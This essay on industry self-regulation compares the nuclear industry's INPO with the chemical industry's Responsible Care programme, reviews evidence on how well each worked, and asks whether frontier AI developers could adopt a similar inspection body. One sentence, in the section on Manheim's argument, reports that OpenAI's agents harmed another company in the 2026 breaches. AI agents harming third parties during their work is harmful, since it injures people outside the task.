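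Operators face penalties beyond embarrassment. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), their collective insurer can read the inspection reports. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership, which would make it harder for the plant to get insurance. INPO has never needed to do this. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks insurance mattered more than reputation. He argues that a federal liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, had made the operators insurers of one another, and that Three Mile Island made them realise this.

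A regulator, the NRC, also backs INPO. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. By 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

Nuclear operators still control INPO, the body that inspects them. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that its board consists of utility chief executives who expect it to be demanding. Operator control could easily have made INPO lenient, but the executives have a reason to prevent this, because an accident at one company's plant could hurt them all.

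### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. INPO reported in 2007 that a typical plant had produced 63% of its maximum output in the early 1980s, while the median plant was by then producing more than 91%. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from six a year at a typical plant to none at most plants. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

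These are INPO's own figures, and plant owners had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns even without INPO. A plant that runs at 91% of its capacity sells 44% more electricity than one that runs at 63%. Another common claim, made in industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009, is that radiation from a commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. That period includes more than 20 years before INPO existed, so the claim can't be evidence for INPO.

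Every operator joined INPO at the start, so researchers have no similar group of American plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also changed its rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits tougher regulation and the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify faults in particular plants. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how operators influenced one another, but they can't show how many accidents that influence prevented.

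INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, when it had been inspecting plants for about two decades, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a badly damaged reactor vessel head. INPO concluded that weaknesses in the plant's safety culture had contributed. It then sent recommendations to every American plant, including that managers study the case, and its inspectors checked that the plants had acted on them. INPO probably made nuclear power safer, given how well its methods fit the operators' incentives, but nobody knows by how much.

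### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join.

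The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but hadn't expelled any for failing to meet the codes.

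In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this was enough. Most chemical companies had not joined, so they could compare members with non-members, which isn't possible for INPO. They used the toxic emissions reported to the government from 1987 to 1996 by 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production.

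Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. A company with a poor record had more to gain from the programme's good name, and nobody checked what it did after joining. When King and Lenox used a method that controls for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, although this method depended on the few companies that had joined or left during the study. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

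Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. The rest of the industry began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old rate. Members' falling emissions alone might have made the programme look like a success, so there is good reason to be careful with INPO's figures too.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. If companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution, a simple comparison will make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For instance, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but shouldn't directly change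 emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a different sample and mostly found no effect, though some calculations showed increases of 7% to 9%. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

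*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found the opposite for accidents. One method suggests that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another puts the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% from the same baseline. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

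The decision rule may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so the company bears a large share of the loss (s). Neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A company that faces no penalty would therefore use the programme's advice on preventing explosions but do less about emissions. If AI developers behave the same way, a voluntary programme would do more to prevent failures that disrupt their own business than to prevent attacks on strangers.

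### What outside certification changed

By 2002, 25% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. The association was already replacing the old codes with a new management system. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings and also mentioned this change and the programme's recognition at a world summit. From 2005, members had to get certification from an outside body.

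King came to see the programme more favourably. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says the industry responded constructively after some initial resistance, and cites evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

Later studies of individual plants are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed small benefits, but probably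 not a large improvement.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious class of process accidents since 2017. These are members' own figures with no comparison to other companies, so they have the same weakness as the evidence of falling emissions in the 1990s.

### Manheim's argument about safety culture

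David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, argues that audits and standards work well only where people already care about safety. There, an audit helps people find what they have missed. Elsewhere, companies treat audits and standards as a formality or find ways around them, as car manufacturers did when they cheated on emissions tests.

Manheim thinks AI lacks most of the conditions that produced a strong safety culture elsewhere:

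- People in AI disagree about what the risks are.
- Most of the harm would be rare, in the future or suffered by others, so developers don't get constant reminders of it.
- Safety cultures usually grow around routines, such as checklists and drills, but many AI risks don't suit a routine.
- AI took its habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from startups that want to move fast.
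- Companies aren't hiring people who care about safety culture, and existing habits are hard to change.

The certification results in chemicals fit his argument fairly well, since outside checks seem to have changed little. INPO fits it less well, because inspection and peer pressure seem to have helped create the safety culture. By Rees's account, nuclear plants had terrible habits when the operators set up INPO. It didn't publish its principles for a strong safety culture until 2004, 25 years after it began. They include making everyone personally responsible for safety and encouraging staff to question what they see. Inspectors now assess the culture at each plant and discuss it with the company's chief executive.

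Manheim wrote before the breaches of 2026 made some of the danger much less remote. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after a serious alarm is the kind of routine he thought AI lacked. He suggests filling that gap with risk analysis, attacks on a company's own systems to find weaknesses, and audits that make poor safety widely known. But nuclear operators share the danger because they work beside the reactor, while the first victim of OpenAI's agents was another company.

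### Could AI developers copy INPO?

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical manufacturers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial, because rivals may gain from an accident |
| Known ways to fail | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| Number of firms | 26 in 2011, all members | About 1,500 in the study, with 160 members in 1996 | Around ten, in several countries |
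| Speed of change | Plants run for decades | Plants run for decades | New models within months |
| Regulator able to step in | The NRC can shut a plant | Regulators enforced pollution laws but not the programme's codes | The EU can impose fines, but the American institute has no such power |

Shared reputation can't explain INPO's success by itself, because the chemical companies had it too. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion instead of their conduct. King later found evidence that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. AI developers could be tempted to do the same. They share some of the blame for one another's failures, as the civil-society lawsuit against five of them suggests, but they can also win customers from a rival that has an accident. Nuclear operators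 had less to gain from one another's accidents because regulation limited competition between them. INPO says they kept sharing safety information after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, so the habit may survive competition once it is established.

INPO's inspectors know a lot about how reactors fail and can measure things like radiation exposure. AI evaluators don't yet have equally reliable measures, although INPO also took a few years to work out what to inspect. INPO's use of staff from other companies as inspectors would be harder to copy. An engineer from Anthropic who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn secrets very valuable to Anthropic, so embedded evaluators from independent organisations are more realistic.

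The small number of frontier developers should make an agreement easier. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists the nuclear industry's 66 sites and 26 owners among the differences from the oil industry that would complicate creating an INPO for oil. But three of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index are Chinese and one is French, so an American body could not easily make them all join. Nuclear operators also had to consider how refusing to join INPO could affect their insurance.

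A two-year inspection cycle would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it shelved the previous version, and an INPO inspection alone takes five or six weeks. Inspectors would need to work inside the companies almost continuously, which would cost more. In 2007, INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, roughly eight times the current budget of the American government's AI institute.

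The lack of a strong regulator is probably the biggest obstacle. King and Lenox suspect that INPO worked because the NRC could punish companies that cheated, a threat Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it, and gave two examples of what can go wrong. In 2004 the American financial markets regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. Electricity companies managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan after political opposition blocked regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. The White House Accord is more like these two programmes than INPO, because it gives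 no agency the job of stepping in when a company fails its own audit.
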